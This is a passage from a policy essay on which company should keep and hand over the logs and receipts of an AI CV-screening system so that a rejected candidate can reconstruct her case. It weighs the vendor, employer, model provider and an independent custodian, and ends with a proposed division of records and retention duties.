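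They acknowledge other limits. A trail gives the order of events but not their causes, so the bank would still have to study its other logs and interview staff to learn why a customer got bad advice. A busy system could also produce millions of entries. To protect privacy, they recommend logging as little personal text as possible and recording access to the trail. These precautions would protect candidates in general, but an investigator could not tell from a log of hashes alone what one candidate's request contained.

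### Should each company keep its own part?

The technical proposals assume that somebody keeps the text behind the hashes. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Brown (2023) suggests four principles for dividing such duties. Under these, regulators would consider what information each company can provide, who has or could have the best incentive to deal with a risk, who can do so most effectively, and what contracts can and cannot achieve.

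One answer is to require each company to log the components it controls. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the deployer of a model behind an API usually controls the prompt, the context and the safeguards around the call, but not the weights, the model updates or what the provider logs. A logging duty that followed this division would never require a company to record something it could not see, and it would let each company keep its trade secrets.

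The candidate would then have to collect the pieces of the record from several companies before any of them deleted its part. Shared identifiers and a common retention period would make this easier, but someone would still have to be made responsible for putting the record together.

Small vendors may object to the cost. If a complete record took up 50 kilobytes, storing the records for a million CVs would take 50 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Securing the data, controlling access and answering requests would cost far more. A standard logging tool and a simple export function would therefore help a small firm more than permission to log less.

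### Should the deployer answer for the whole record?

The employer is the company the candidate knows, and it made the decision about her. Brown cites a 2022 letter from European civil society groups arguing that the companies deploying a system are best placed to handle logging, because they are closest to how people use it. The same groups opposed shifting all safety duties to these companies, which often lack the skills and access to change the system.

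An employer cannot log information that its vendor does not share, and it may be too small to negotiate for more. Brown thinks regulators should take this weak bargaining position into account, perhaps by issuing guidance on contracts. An employer that fears a discrimination claim also has a reason to get rid of the evidence.

The duty is more reasonable if the employer has to obtain the record rather than create it. The law could give the employer a right to the vendor's records, and the vendor a right to the model provider's, so that the candidate would need to write only to the employer. If courts counted a missing record against the employer, the employer would have a strong reason to use its right before a dispute began.

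### Should the model provider keep everything?

The model provider is best placed to investigate the model. It can compare complaints from several vendors, as with the misread nursing licences, and test the version that was running at the time. Brown cites researchers who argue that saving time-stamped versions of a system, as companies do with self-driving vehicles, will be the most important means of accountability. Only the provider can save such versions of a closed model.

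Brown uses the principle of effectiveness to give the API developer the main responsibility for finding and fixing risks, since only the developer can change the model. This is a good reason to make the developer preserve old versions, but a much weaker reason to make it store every CV. Even if it did, it would still lack the original file and the recruiter's decision. A store of job applications, medical notes and legal documents from thousands of customers would also attract thieves, and a single breach could expose them all.

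*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* adds the objection, on the deployer's behalf, that access to user logs could reveal how a company has built its product. The survey treats the division of responsibility between model developers and deployers as unresolved. It focuses mainly on research into the effects of AI, but notes that courts may also need logs, including when the injured person never used the system.

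One technique it suggests is secure multi-party computation, which lets several companies calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. Three vendors and a model provider could use it to count how many nurses had received the same wrong answer, which could help to find a pattern. It would not let an investigator read what had happened to one nurse, so it could not help to reconstruct an individual case.

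*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) proposes different levels of access to data for high-risk uses. Companies would release privacy-protected data, academics could see limited samples, auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand records much as a court can. This answers many objections about privacy and secrecy. But the privacy-protected event logs would contain deliberate statistical noise, which makes them unsuitable for individual cases. An injured person would have no access of her own and would depend on a regulator taking up her complaint.

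Customer-held storage, as in Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, further weakens the case for a central store. If software can look for misuse in data that the customer holds, an investigator could also examine it there, provided the customer has to keep the text.

### Should an independent custodian hold the records?

A neutral organisation could keep copies that neither the vendor nor the model provider can alter, and those copies would survive if the vendor went bankrupt. Ojewale and colleagues mention a shared ledger run by a neutral party as one option, but do not say who would run or pay for it. A ledger that held complete CVs would create the same security problem as a central store at the model provider, and would add another company to trust.

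Sello shows how a custodian could hold much less. It publishes receipts in a log that several independent witnesses vouch for, and encrypts each one so that only the agent's owner can read it. Outsiders can still see a code derived from the agent's access token and which service signed the receipt. If the owner loses the decryption key, the old receipts become unreadable.

Hashing alone doesn't hide a score from 0 to 100, because anyone with the hash could hash all 101 possibilities and compare the results. The vendor can prevent this by adding a long random number to the score before hashing it, keeping that number secret and storing it with the record.

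A custodian may also return an incomplete set of records. Figuera points out that a log operator could supply ten valid receipts when twenty exist, and each of the ten would pass every check. Possible remedies are to make the operator sign a statement that the list is complete, to download the whole log, or to send receipts to several logs. None of these helps if the vendor and the model provider agree to invent a record, or if a service never issues a receipt.

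### A division that follows these arguments

No single company is well placed to keep all the records, but the objections are mostly to storing text in the wrong place. Dividing the records as follows would avoid the worst of these objections in the CV case.

| Company | What it keeps | What it must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The CV text, the full request and answer, document searches, tool results, the score and the cut-off | The complete record to the employer on request |
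| Employer | The original CV, the recruiter's decision and the reasons | The vendor's record and its own to the candidate or an authority |
| Model provider | The model version, server configuration, filter results and any text it added | A signed receipt to the vendor for every request, and the rest to an investigator under confidentiality |
| Independent custodian | The latest hash of each company's log | The hash to anyone investigating a dispute |

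The model provider would also keep retired versions available for testing as long as the vendor must keep its records. That may be the most expensive part, because a large model needs specialised chips to run. The provider could store the weights cheaply and load them only when an investigator needs them. This would be slow, but probably fast enough for a dispute that is already 200 days old.

All four would need the same retention period. Otherwise, the vendor could delete the CV text after six months, leaving the candidate with a valid receipt for a document that no longer exists.
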